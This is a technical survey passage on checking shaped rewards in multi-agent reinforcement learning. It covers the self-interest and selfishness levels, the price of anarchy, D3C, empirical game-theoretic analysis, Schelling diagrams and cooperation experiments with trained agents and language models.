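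A team reward always makes the outcome with the highest total an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the total beyond its maximum, but there may be other equilibria. The outcome is the only equilibrium if every switch to cooperation raises the total, whatever the other agents do. Willis and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a social dilemma, so their result is correct but does not apply to the second game. Designers should check the condition before relying on a team reward.

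The team reward also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates with probability 1/6. Its welfare is about 1.83, slightly below the 2 that mutual defection gives. An agent prefers to cooperate when its partner cooperates with probability above 1/6, so agents that start by choosing at random will probably learn to cooperate, but agents that already defect almost all the time have no individual reason to stop.

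Reward exchange can remove the bad equilibrium, but only if the agents give away more than 4/7 of their rewards. A lone cooperator receives $4-7s$, where $s$ is the share each agent keeps, and this is more than 1 only if $s<3/7$. At $s=0$ the agents swap rewards, which has the same effect as the DRIVE payoff swap and makes cooperation dominant in both games.

### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues call a dilemma resolved when cooperation is dominant. The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share $s$ that allows this. It is 0.6 in the first game, subject to the caution above about ties at the boundary. A high value means agents need to share only a little.

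The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 differ because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, the lone defector's payoff is 4 instead of 5, so defecting gains 1 in both cases. Both thresholds are then 0.75, and there is no range in which one agent exploits the other.

Cooperation can also be partial. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* gives an example in which $n$ agents each have one dollar and can contribute any part of it to a public fund. The fund multiplies each agent's early contributions by $k_1$ and later ones by a smaller number $k_2$, then divides the result equally. An agent that contributes one more dollar loses the share $s$ it would have kept and receives $k/n$ through the fund and the transfers, where $k$ is the multiplier on that dollar, so it contributes as long as $s<k/n$. With four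 agents, $k_1=3$ and $k_2=2$, agents contribute everything if $s$ is below 0.5, part of their dollar if $s$ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and nothing if $s$ is above 0.75. The self-interest level of 0.5 does not reflect the partial benefit that agents would already get at $s=0.6$.

Equal sharing can also require agents to give away more of their rewards than necessary. Suppose three agents sit in a circle, and each can either keep a reward of 1 or give 3 to the next agent. Let $s$ be the fraction of its reward that each agent keeps. With equal sharing, an agent that cooperates loses $s$ and gets back $3(1-s)/2$, because the next agent splits what it gives away between the other two. Cooperation is worthwhile up to $s=0.6$. If the next agent sends its whole transfer to the agent that helped it, that agent gets back $3(1-s)$, and cooperation is worthwhile up to $s=0.75$. With ten agents, equal sharing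 requires agents to give away 75% of their rewards, while transfers to the agent that helped still require only 25%.

### Finding the smallest transfers

In general, Willis and colleagues let $t_{ij}$ be the proportion of agent $i$'s reward that goes to agent $j$. They find the smallest transfers with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

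$$\max z\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_{ii}\ge z,\qquad t_{ij}\ge0,\qquad\sum_j t_{ij}=1,$$

$$\sum_k t_{ki}\big(r_k(C,a_{-i})-r_k(D,a_{-i})\big)\ge0\quad\text{for every }i\text{ and }a_{-i}.$$

The last constraint requires that agent $i$ not lose by cooperating, after all transfers, whatever the others do. The variable $z$ is the smallest share that any agent keeps for itself, and its highest possible value is the general self-interest level.

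In the first prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and adds 3 to its partner's reward. If both agents keep a share $s$ of their own reward, the constraint is $2s\le3(1-s)$, which again gives a maximum of 0.6. In the second game, the tightest constraint comes from cooperating with a defector, where the agent gives up 4 and adds 3 to its partner's reward. The constraint $4s\le3(1-s)$ gives a maximum of $3/7$, so the program detects the problem that a team reward leaves unsolved.

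Willis and colleagues also describe a three-agent game in which the total reward is highest when exactly one agent defects. The game is symmetric, and reward exchange preserves this symmetry, so reward exchange cannot make one particular agent defect. Unequal transfers can, if the agents agree in advance which one will defect. Every agent then keeps only 3/11 of its reward.

### The selfishness level

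Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add $\alpha$ times social welfare to every agent's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some pure equilibrium has the highest possible welfare. (Strictly, it is the limit of such values, in case there is no smallest one.)

To calculate it, they compare what an agent gains by deviating from a best outcome with what the group loses:

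$$\frac{p_i(s_i',s_{-i})-p_i(s)}{SW(s)-SW(s_i',s_{-i})}.$$

Here $s$ is a joint action with the highest social welfare $SW$, and $p_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff. The largest such ratio among profitable deviations is the $\alpha$ needed to make $s$ an equilibrium. If several joint actions tie for the highest welfare, the selfishness level is the smallest of their $\alpha$ values, leaving out any joint action from which an agent could profitably move to another in the tie.

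In the first prisoner's dilemma, a deviator gains $5-3=2$ and welfare falls by $6-5=1$, so the selfishness level is 2. In the second, a deviator gains 1 and welfare falls by 5, so the level is 0.2, which makes the second game look ten times easier.

The low selfishness level correctly shows that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium with very little sharing, but it does not show that mutual defection remains one. Each agent gets $1+2\alpha$ from mutual defection and $-3+\alpha$ from cooperating alone, so mutual defection is an equilibrium for every $\alpha$, however large. The loss from cooperating alone makes the second game difficult, and the selfishness level does not account for that deviation.

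The selfishness level and reward exchange use different scales, but one converts into the other. With $n$ agents, adding $\alpha SW$ gives the same preferences as reward exchange with

$$s=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+n\alpha}.$$

For two agents, $\alpha=2$ corresponds to $s=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.2$ corresponds to $s=6/7$. In the first game, cooperation becomes dominant once $s$ falls below 0.6. In the second, mutual cooperation only becomes an equilibrium at $s=6/7$, and even an infinite $\alpha$ lowers $s$ only to 0.5, which is still above $3/7$.

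Apt and Schäfer consider requiring every equilibrium to have the highest welfare, but find this unpromising because the amount of sharing needed is often infinite. An infinite result is useful when checking a shaped reward, because it means that no amount of this kind of sharing will remove the bad equilibrium.

### A shared resource that two agents can exhaust

The selfishness level can also make a game look harder than it is. In a version of the tragedy of the commons that Apt and Schäfer analyse, each agent takes a fraction $x_i$ of a resource, which loses value as the total taken rises. An agent's payoff is $x_i(1-\sum_j x_j)$, or 0 if the total exceeds 1. Welfare is highest, at 0.25, when the agents together take half the resource.

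The selfishness level of this game is infinite. If two agents each take 0.25 and one then takes 0.01 more, that agent gains 0.0024 while welfare falls by 0.0001. The ratio of gain to welfare loss is 24, and it grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks, so no finite $\alpha$ makes the exact optimum an equilibrium.

But a small $\alpha$ makes a nearly optimal outcome an equilibrium. At $\alpha=1$, both agents take $2/7$ in one equilibrium, and welfare is about 0.245, or 98% of the optimum. Without sharing, both take $1/3$ in the corresponding equilibrium, and welfare is 89% of the optimum.

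The game also has a much worse equilibrium in which both agents take everything and get 0. If one agent takes less, the other still exhausts the resource, so neither gains, even when both receive the total reward. An infinite selfishness level does not distinguish this total loss from the 2% loss in the other equilibrium, so the designer has to list the equilibria and score each one.

### Price of anarchy and price of stability

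Two standard measures score equilibria by their welfare. The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the best equilibrium. If agents have costs instead of payoffs, both ratios are inverted. The ideal value is 1 in either case.

| Game and share kept | Price of stability | Price of anarchy, pure equilibria | Price of anarchy, with mixed equilibria |
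|---|---|---|---|
| First game, $s=1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First game, $s=0.7$ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| First game, $s=0.5$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second game, $s=1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second game, $s=0.5$ | 1 | 3 | 3.27 |

In the second game, the team reward lowers the price of stability from 3 to 1 but does not lower the price of anarchy, and raises it if mixed equilibria count. The selfishness level depends only on whether the price of stability has reached 1, so the second game scores well on it.

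These ratios can change when the same constant is added to every payoff, even though the agents' choices do not. In the first game, adding 10 to every payoff lowers the price of anarchy from $6/2=3$ to $26/22$, or about 1.18. Apt and Schäfer point out that the selfishness level stays the same under such a shift. A designer should report the welfare of each equilibrium alongside the ratio.

### When altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse

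The rise in the price of anarchy in the second game is part of a more general pattern. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) study agents that minimise $1-\alpha$ times their own cost plus $\alpha$ times the total cost. In one example, $n$ agents each choose between a facility that costs 1 and another that costs $n/(1-\alpha)$, and the users of a facility split its cost equally.

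It is an equilibrium for every agent to use the expensive facility. With ten agents and $\alpha=0.5$, that facility costs 20 and each agent pays 2. An agent that moves alone to the cheap one pays 1 and so saves 1, but the total cost rises from 20 to 21 because the other nine still pay for the expensive facility. An agent that weighs its own cost and the total equally gains nothing by moving, whereas a selfish agent would move. The worst equilibrium among selfish agents costs up to 10 times the optimum, and $\alpha=0.5$ raises this to 20 times. As in the second prisoner's dilemma, concern for the total discourages an agent from making the first move towards a better outcome.

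The effect also occurs in traffic. In linear congestion games, the delay on each road grows in proportion to the number of drivers, plus a constant. Chen and colleagues restate a result by Caragiannis and co-authors that the price of anarchy for these games, in the worst case, is

$$\frac{5+4\alpha}{2+\alpha}.$$

The price of anarchy rises from 2.5 for selfish drivers to 3 for drivers who care only about the total. Over the same range, an upper bound on the price of stability falls from 2 to 1. So altruism improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium but weakens it for the worst.

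This does not happen in every game. When every driver chooses one road from the same set, the corresponding bound for pure equilibria is $4/(3+\alpha)$, which falls from 1.33 to 1 as altruism increases. These bounds are all worst cases over a class of games, so the equilibria of a particular game can be much better. They are a reason to calculate the equilibria after adding a prosocial reward, but they do not show that such rewards usually fail.

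*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) considers traffic in which some drivers are fully altruistic, such as a fleet of benevolent self-driving cars, and the rest are selfish. For a class of road networks, this mix can make traffic worse than if every driver were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic and disappears as the proportion approaches 0 or 1.

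### Training agents to lower the price of anarchy

Calculating the price of anarchy requires finding both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium, which is impractical in large games. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) replaces this measure with a local estimate that agents can reduce while they learn. Each agent chooses how to divide its losses, or negative rewards, among the group. The proportions add up to 1, so the group's total loss does not change.

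The local price of anarchy considers only the joint policies on a short line between the current policies and those after the next learning step. To a close approximation for small steps, it is at most

$$\max_i\left\{1+\Delta t\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i+\frac{\|\nabla_{x_i}f_i\|^2}{\bar\mu f_i}\right)\right\},$$

where $f_i$ is agent $i$'s loss after mixing, $x_i$ are the parameters of its policy, $\Delta t$ is the step size and $\bar\mu$ is a constant that the designer sets. The first term inside the inner maximum is positive when the agent's loss is rising. The second is positive when the agent could still lower its loss by changing its own policy.

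An agent therefore keeps its current proportions while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises. In reinforcement learning, where it cannot calculate the derivatives it needs, it tries a small random change in the proportions for a while and moves in the opposite direction if its loss increases.

The clearest test is a road network with four drivers. Without a shortcut, each trip takes 65 minutes. When the shortcut opens, a driver always saves time by taking it if the others keep their routes, so selfish drivers all take it and each trip takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is $80/65$, or about 1.23. With D3C, the drivers' average travel time came close to the optimum. In a ten-agent prisoner's dilemma with continuous actions, D3C reached the optimum across 1,000 runs, while ordinary learners provably end up at the worse equilibrium.

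The team also tested D3C in larger environments, including Cleanup, where five agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Agents trained on the total reward always split into three that ate and two that cleaned without earning anything. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned a positive return. D3C also produced better results than selfish training, both for the group and for individual agents. Gemp and colleagues could not calculate the price of anarchy in these environments, so they compared returns instead. Willis and colleagues note that D3C earned less in total than fully cooperative agents.

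A low local estimate does not rule out a bad equilibrium. Suppose the agents in the second prisoner's dilemma have learned to defect and their policies have stopped changing. Both terms inside the maximum are then 0, so the bound is 1, the best possible value, even though the game's price of anarchy is at least 3. The practical version adds a small constant that can keep the proportions changing. A designer who uses D3C to find better rewards therefore still has to check the equilibria of those rewards.

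### What limits exact calculation

The payoff table grows quickly with the number of agents. With two actions per agent, the linear program needs $n2^{n-1}$ constraints to rule out defection, which is 5,120 for ten agents and more than 10 million for twenty. Finding all mixed equilibria also takes a lot of computation. For two agents with ten actions each, there are 1,046,529 pairs of action sets to try, and with three or more agents the equations become nonlinear.

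Looking only for pure equilibria does not always solve the problem. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, find that congestion games with partly altruistic agents often have no pure equilibrium. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every such game.

Memory also makes the table larger. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a deterministic policy that remembers the last pair of moves specifies a first move and a reply to each of the four possible pairs. Each agent has 32 such policies, so the table has 1,024 cells. In an environment with 20 states and four actions, each agent has about a trillion deterministic policies even without memory. This is why *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates the self-interest level in larger environments by training agents.

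Results from the one-round game may not hold when the game is repeated. Willis and colleagues argue that a fixed number of rounds leaves the self-interest level unchanged, because agents will cooperate in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. This reasoning excludes threats that an agent would not want to carry out. Suppose two agents play the first prisoner's dilemma five times, each receiving half the total reward. Both plan to defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards, but if the other cooperates in the first round, they will defect in every remaining round. If both follow the plan, each earns $1+4\times3=13$. An agent that cooperates in the first round can earn at most $5\times2.5=12.5$. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although carrying out the threat would reduce the reward of the agent that made it.

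The table also includes only the actions that the designer thought of. In the first prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is dominant if agents share half their rewards. But if an agent can defect and hide its gain from the exchange, it keeps all 5 instead of earning 3 by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. No calculation on the original table would reveal this, because hiding the reward is not one of its actions.

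## Empirical games built from trained policies

A large environment has too many possible policies to list in a payoff table, but a designer can have a handful of trained policies play one another in simulation and record their average returns. This produces an empirical game, a payoff table in which each strategy is a whole policy. The designer can then find and score its equilibria as in any other small game.

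### The procedure

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the method to a 2001 dissertation on bidding in supply chains and describe it as a loop. To check a shaped reward, a designer would go through these steps:

1. Choose a few policies, for instance some trained on the intended reward and some on the shaped reward.
2. Simulate every combination of them many times.
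3. Average the returns to fill in the payoff table.
4. Find the equilibria of the table.
5. Look for a policy outside the table that would earn more against one of these equilibria. If there is one, add it and go back to step 2.

Suppose the designer starts with two policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma at $\gamma=0.9$, always cooperate and tit-for-tat. Both cooperate in every round against each other and themselves, so every return is 30 and every combination is an equilibrium. In step 5 the designer finds that always defecting earns 50 against an agent that always cooperates, and adds this third policy. The row agent's returns are now as follows.

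| | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Two agents that always cooperate are no longer an equilibrium, because either could earn 50 instead of 30 by defecting. Two tit-for-tat players are still an equilibrium, because a defector earns only 14 against tit-for-tat. Mutual defection, which the first table could not have contained, is also an equilibrium, and it gives each agent only 10.

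In larger environments, step 5 usually means training a new policy against the current equilibrium. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a popular version of the method, repeats this automatically. The new policy must maximise the reward being tested, because a policy that exploits the others under the shaped reward may score poorly under the intended one. A designer who cares about both rewards therefore has to run a separate search for each.

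### The number of combinations

With seven agents and two policies, there are $2^7=128$ ways to assign policies to agents. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents using each policy matters, which leaves eight combinations, from no agents using the first policy to all seven. For $n$ interchangeable agents and $k$ policies, the number is

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}.$$

When seven agents are interchangeable, five policies give 330 combinations, compared with 78,125 when they are not. Agents with different roles, such as buyers and sellers, are interchangeable only within their role, so the reduction is smaller.

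The designer can score one set of logged episodes with both the intended and the shaped reward, because both are functions of the states and joint actions. This gives two payoff tables for the same policies. The designer finds the equilibria in the shaped table and looks up their welfare in the intended one. If the shaped reward is a network that changed during training, the designer has to score all the episodes with one saved version.

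### Errors in the payoffs

Average returns from simulation contain random errors, which can create or remove equilibria. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that if every estimated payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, any Nash equilibrium of the estimated table has a true Nash gap of at most $2\varepsilon$, counting only deviations to policies in the table.

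In the estimated table, no deviation from the equilibrium gains anything. A deviation's true payoff is at most $\varepsilon$ above its estimate, and the equilibrium's true payoff is at most $\varepsilon$ below its estimate, so the true gain from deviating is at most $2\varepsilon$.

To choose the number of episodes, a designer can use a bound from Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*. Let $c$ be the width of the range of possible returns, $K$ the number of different payoffs in the table and $\delta$ the acceptable chance that some payoff is off by more than $\varepsilon$. It is then enough to simulate each combination

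$$m=\frac{c^2\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

times. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the designer wants $\varepsilon=0.05$ with 95% confidence. For seven interchangeable agents and two policies, the table has 14 different payoffs and each combination needs 1,266 episodes, or about 10,000 in total. With five policies there are 1,050 payoffs, and each combination needs 2,130 episodes. That is less than twice as many, but the total rises to about 700,000 because there are 330 combinations.

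Published tables are often based on much less data. Tuyls and colleagues analysed three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, with 63, 65 and 133 games for the three pairings. They could guarantee $\varepsilon=0.15$ with a probability of at least 0.78. Even if that bound holds, a player at the estimated equilibrium might be able to raise its chance of winning by up to 30 percentage points by switching to another version. They also built a three-by-three table for a simplified poker game from 100 samples per cell, with outcomes between −13 and 13. By the formula above, $\varepsilon$ is about 4.7 at 95% confidence, so the bound on the Nash gap is 9.4. This bound is almost uninformative because it is larger than the whole range of the estimated payoffs, which run from −6.10 to 1.06.

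The bound assumes the noisiest returns that the range allows, and most environments are less noisy. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, account for the variance of the returns. If the standard deviation of the returns is known to be at most a tenth of the range, the two-policy table above needs only about 135 episodes per combination. Their algorithm estimates the variance as it runs and stops simulating a combination once its payoffs are accurate enough.

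### Why the worst equilibrium remains uncertain

Accurate payoffs do not guarantee an accurate estimate of the worst equilibrium's welfare. Consider a one-round game with these payoffs for the row agent.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0.99 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the worse one has a welfare of 2. If the payoff estimated at 0.99 were instead estimated at 1.01, cooperation would be dominant in the estimated table, and the table's only equilibrium would have a welfare of 6. An error of 0.02 in one payoff would therefore triple the estimated welfare of the worst equilibrium.

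Areyan Viqueria and colleagues show that a designer can avoid missing equilibria by also accepting approximate ones. If the estimated payoffs are off by at most $\varepsilon$, every true equilibrium has an estimated Nash gap of at most $2\varepsilon$, so the designer keeps every joint policy within that bound. Each of these has a true gap of at most $4\varepsilon$. In the example, mutual defection has an estimated gap of 0.01, which is below $2\varepsilon=0.04$, so the designer keeps it. The lowest estimated welfare among the kept joint policies, minus $\varepsilon$ for each agent, is therefore a lower bound on welfare at the equilibria of the true restricted game.

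The lower bound may be far too low. If the true payoff were 1.01 and the estimate were exact, mutual defection would still pass the test, although it is not an equilibrium. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that the worst approximate equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the worst exact one. The price of anarchy is difficult to estimate for the same reason. More data helps only if it makes $\varepsilon$ small enough to distinguish payoffs that are close.

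Other measures are easier to estimate. Cousins and colleagues show that the welfare of a particular joint policy, its Nash gap and the highest welfare in the table all change by at most a fixed multiple of the payoff error. This holds if welfare is the average return or the return of the worst-off agent, but not if it is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the returns. For example, if two agents earn 1 and 0, their Nash welfare is 0, but estimating the second return as 0.01 raises the estimated welfare to 0.1, ten times the payoff error.

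### Schelling diagrams

When many interchangeable agents each choose between a cooperating policy and a defecting one, a Schelling diagram shows the whole empirical game. The horizontal axis gives the number of other agents that cooperate. One line shows an additional agent's payoff if it cooperates, and another shows its payoff if it defects.

Suppose seven agents harvest a shared stock, each with either a restrained or a greedy policy. If $k$ of the other six are restrained, a restrained agent earns $10+5k$ and a greedy one earns $20+5k$. Switching from restrained to greedy always gains an agent 10 and lowers each other agent's reward by 5, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to be greedy. Each agent then earns 20, compared with 40 if all are restrained.

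If the lines cross, there may be an equilibrium in which some agents cooperate and others defect. A group with $k$ cooperators is an equilibrium if no cooperator would earn more by defecting while the other $k-1$ cooperate, and no defector would earn more by joining the $k$ cooperators.

The designer can use the same episodes to calculate the effect of reward exchange, where $s$ is again the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. An agent that becomes greedy keeps $10s$ of its gain and loses $5(1-s)$ in transfers from the others. The net change is

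$$10s-5(1-s)=15s-5,$$

so restraint is better when $s$ is below 1/3. At $s=0.25$ the restrained line is higher by 1.25 everywhere, and the only equilibrium between these two policies is for all seven agents to be restrained. But agents that train at $s=0.25$ might learn a third policy that is better than both.

### Estimating the self-interest level by training

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* combines training with Schelling diagrams to estimate the self-interest level, the largest $s$ at which all agents prefer to cooperate. The experiments use three environments from Melting Pot, a multi-agent test suite.

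In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back faster when more remain in a patch, and an empty patch never recovers. Clean Up also has seven agents, but its apples grow only if someone cleans a river. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater, everyone equally, or everyone except the eater. A fourth kind destroys the mushrooms that reward only the eater.

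The team first trained agents that kept all of their reward, starting with one agent and adding the others one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four did well, but groups of five to seven ate all the apples, so none could grow back. The team then lowered $s$ in steps and trained the same policies for another 9,000 episodes at each value. They repeated the process with five random seeds.

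They found the value of $s$ with the highest average total reward and compared the other values with it using Dunnett's test. The estimate is the largest $s$ whose average is not significantly lower than the highest. In the table, $p$ is the probability of a shortfall at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. They treated $p$ below 0.1 as significant.

| Share kept | Commons Harvest, total reward | $p$ | Clean Up, total reward | $p$ |
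|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | 0.01 | | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 540 | highest | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | highest |
| 0.22 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | | | 4,313 | 0.17 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. With the more common threshold of 0.05 for $p$, the Clean Up estimate would also be between 0.29 and 0.33.

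Another weakness of the test is that failing to find a significant difference does not show that two averages are equal. Fewer seeds make a real shortfall harder to detect, so a value of $s$ that is too high is more likely to pass. In Clean Up, $s=0.29$ came close to passing even though its average was almost 10% below the highest. A designer could instead set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and require evidence that the true shortfall is smaller.

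The team also measured cooperation against the best result of their own training, which may fall short of the true optimum. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward together collected less than one agent did alone. They would have done better if one had used the policy learned alone and the other six had stayed out of its way.

The Schelling diagrams show that both environments are social dilemmas, at least for the policies the team tested. For each diagram, the team paired a selfish policy, trained without reward exchange, with a cooperative policy, trained at the estimated level of exchange, and ran 225 episodes for every mix of the two. In Commons Harvest, an agent always earned more with the selfish policy, but welfare rose with each agent that used the cooperative one. In Clean Up, welfare jumped between one and two cooperators, because two agents must clean at once to reduce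 the pollution. Rescoring these episodes with reward exchange at $s=0.29$ or $s=0.25$ would directly test whether the cooperative policy had become the better reply.

Total reward can also mask an unequal division of work. In a recorded Clean Up run with reward exchange, one agent became a full-time cleaner and harvested no apples. It earned a share of the reward from the apples others picked, so its return would fall to zero if the transfers stopped after training.

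### Does convergence show that no other equilibrium exists?

The team deliberately started from selfish policies. They argue that if such policies become cooperative once agents share rewards, cooperative equilibria are probably the only attractors (outcomes that learning settles on). Starting from selfish policies is a better test than starting from random ones, but the conclusion is too strong for the evidence.

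Five seeds is a small sample. Even if 45% of starting points led to a selfish outcome, all five runs would still end in cooperation about 5% of the time. The runs also did not all start from fully selfish play at the value of $s$ being tested. By the time $s$ reached 0.29 in Commons Harvest, the policies had already trained with smaller amounts of sharing. At $s=0.46$ the total reward averaged 208 with a standard deviation of 231, so some runs had probably already recovered while others were still collapsing.

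A game can also have an equilibrium that these learners don't reach. For example, mutual defection is an equilibrium of the second prisoner's dilemma in the previous section under a team reward, but learners that explore enough to cooperate more than a sixth of the time would never settle there.

A further experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* shows that the agents' starting policies affect the result. Agents that had only trained alone learned to cooperate even when $s$ was slightly above the estimated range, although more slowly. The team concludes that a selfish outcome may still be possible at such values and recommends the lower estimate. The estimate is therefore a useful setting for escaping selfish play with a particular training method, but it does not prove that cooperation is dominant, which the definition of the self-interest level requires.

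### When the learner misses a better response

In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered welfare. The Schelling diagram helps explain this by showing that welfare was highest when one of the five agents used the selfish policy. The environment was therefore not a social dilemma by the team's definition, which requires every switch to cooperation to raise welfare.

Agents also generally earned more by using the cooperative policy. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms therefore leads the others to eat more of them later, and it receives a share each time.

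Agents that trained in the full group from the start, using the standard learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), did not discover this and ate almost only red mushrooms. The benefit of a green mushroom was hard to learn because it came many steps later, through the actions of other agents. Agents that began alone received the full reward of 2 from each green mushroom and kept eating them as the group grew.

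The team describes the selfish outcome as an equilibrium, but also finds that an individual agent would benefit from switching to the cooperative policy, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium even though training converged to it. A designer who saw only this run might have blamed the reward, when the problem was the learning algorithm. The Schelling diagram revealed the problem only because the team had included another policy, trained in a different way.

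### Choosing between training methods

Both Schelling diagrams for the social dilemmas use one training run for each kind of policy, and another run might produce a policy that behaves differently. In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Wellman (2024) account for this variation by treating each training algorithm as a strategy in a game. Choosing an algorithm means drawing one of its trained policies at random.

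One study tested 17 methods, including three simple hand-written ones, in two versions of a negotiation game in which two agents divide a set of goods. Each method had ten seeds, and every pair of policies played 20,000 games. To measure uncertainty, the study repeated the following procedure a million times: draw ten seeds for each method from the original ten, allowing repeats, build a payoff table from the drawn policies, and calculate its equilibria and scores.

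Li and Wellman compared two ways to rank the methods. One averages a method's payoff against all 17 methods, and the other measures how much less it earns against an equilibrium opponent than the best available method does. In the first negotiation game, G-Search-IDPPO ranked third by average payoff but eighth by the equilibrium measure, while R-NaD ranked sixth by average payoff and third by the equilibrium measure. The averages include easy opponents, such as one that accepts every offer, and success against them may matter little in practice. The equilibrium ranking also has a weakness, because it depends on which equilibrium the researchers choose when there are several. Li and Wellman chose the one that spreads probability most evenly over the methods.

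A designer could use the same procedure to compare rewards. Each owner would choose whether to train its agent on the intended reward or the shaped reward, and the payoffs would be the owners' returns under the intended reward. If training on the shaped reward is an equilibrium of this game, no owner gains by switching its own agent to the intended reward. This test is useful for open systems, where each owner decides how to train its agent.

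### Evolutionary dynamics

An equilibrium of the table may be hard to reach from realistic starting points. Tuyls and colleagues study this with the replicator dynamics, which model a large population whose members tend to switch to more successful policies. Let $x_l$ be the share of the population using policy $l$, and let $A$ be the payoff table. Then

$$\dot x_l=x_l\big((Ax)_l-x^\top Ax\big),$$

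so a policy's share grows if its average payoff is above the population's average.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a share $y$ of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Tit-for-tat earns $9+21y$ on average and defection earns $10+4y$. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if its share is above 1/17, or about 6%. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but the population reaches it only if the share of tit-for-tat players starts below that threshold.

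The dynamics may never settle. In the Go data, Tuyls and colleagues found that a version of AlphaGo with only a value network beat one with only a policy network. The policy-network version beat an older program named Zen, but Zen beat the value-network version, so the population cycles among the three. A ranking by a single score, such as the Elo ratings used in chess, cannot represent this cycle.

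### Games between language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds empirical games from six language models. Every possible combination of the models plays four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the unmodified one-round games, the models consistently defected.

The team then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds. With reputation, players meet new partners and can see how those partners behaved before. With mediation, players can let a mediator choose their actions, and its choice depends on who else has delegated. With contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

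Contracts are closest to reward shaping because they change the payoffs through transfers between the players. In the team's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 1.5, both get 1.5 when only one defects. Cooperation is then dominant, since it gives 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector. This requires the players to agree to the contract first.

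The team proves that each mechanism can support any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. The theorem does not show whether the original equilibrium disappears. Always defecting, for instance, is still an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experiments help show which outcome the models reach. Contracts and mediation were the most effective, while cooperation through repetition declined sharply when co-players varied.

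Tewolde and colleagues also applied the replicator dynamics to the models' payoffs. With the mechanisms in place, selection for higher individual payoffs made cooperation more frequent. This is encouraging for open systems, where users can switch to whichever model earns them more. But the dynamics only change how common the six models are, so they do not show what would happen if someone trained a new model to exploit the others.

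### What a restricted set of policies cannot show

A Nash gap calculated from an empirical game is a lower bound on the true gap, apart from sampling error. An agent that can gain by switching to another policy in the table can also do so in the full game, so a large gap is good evidence against an equilibrium. A gap of zero is much weaker evidence for one, because the table may not include the best deviation. In the first table for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always cooperate had a gap of 0. Their true gap is 20, which no number of additional episodes between the two original policies would have revealed.

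The table may also leave out equilibria, so the lowest equilibrium welfare in it can be much higher than the true worst case. In the same example, welfare was 60 in every equilibrium of the first table, but it is 20 when both agents always defect. The bounds on sampling error do not cover this problem, since they only limit the difference between an estimated table and the exact table for the same policies.

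Adding more seeds of one algorithm may not help much, because every run can miss the same strategy, as the agents in Externality Mushrooms did. A better set includes policies from different algorithms and stages of training, some trained on the intended reward and some on the shaped one, along with a few simple hand-written policies. Even then, the reliability of a claim that no agent can gain by deviating depends on how thorough the search for a better policy was.

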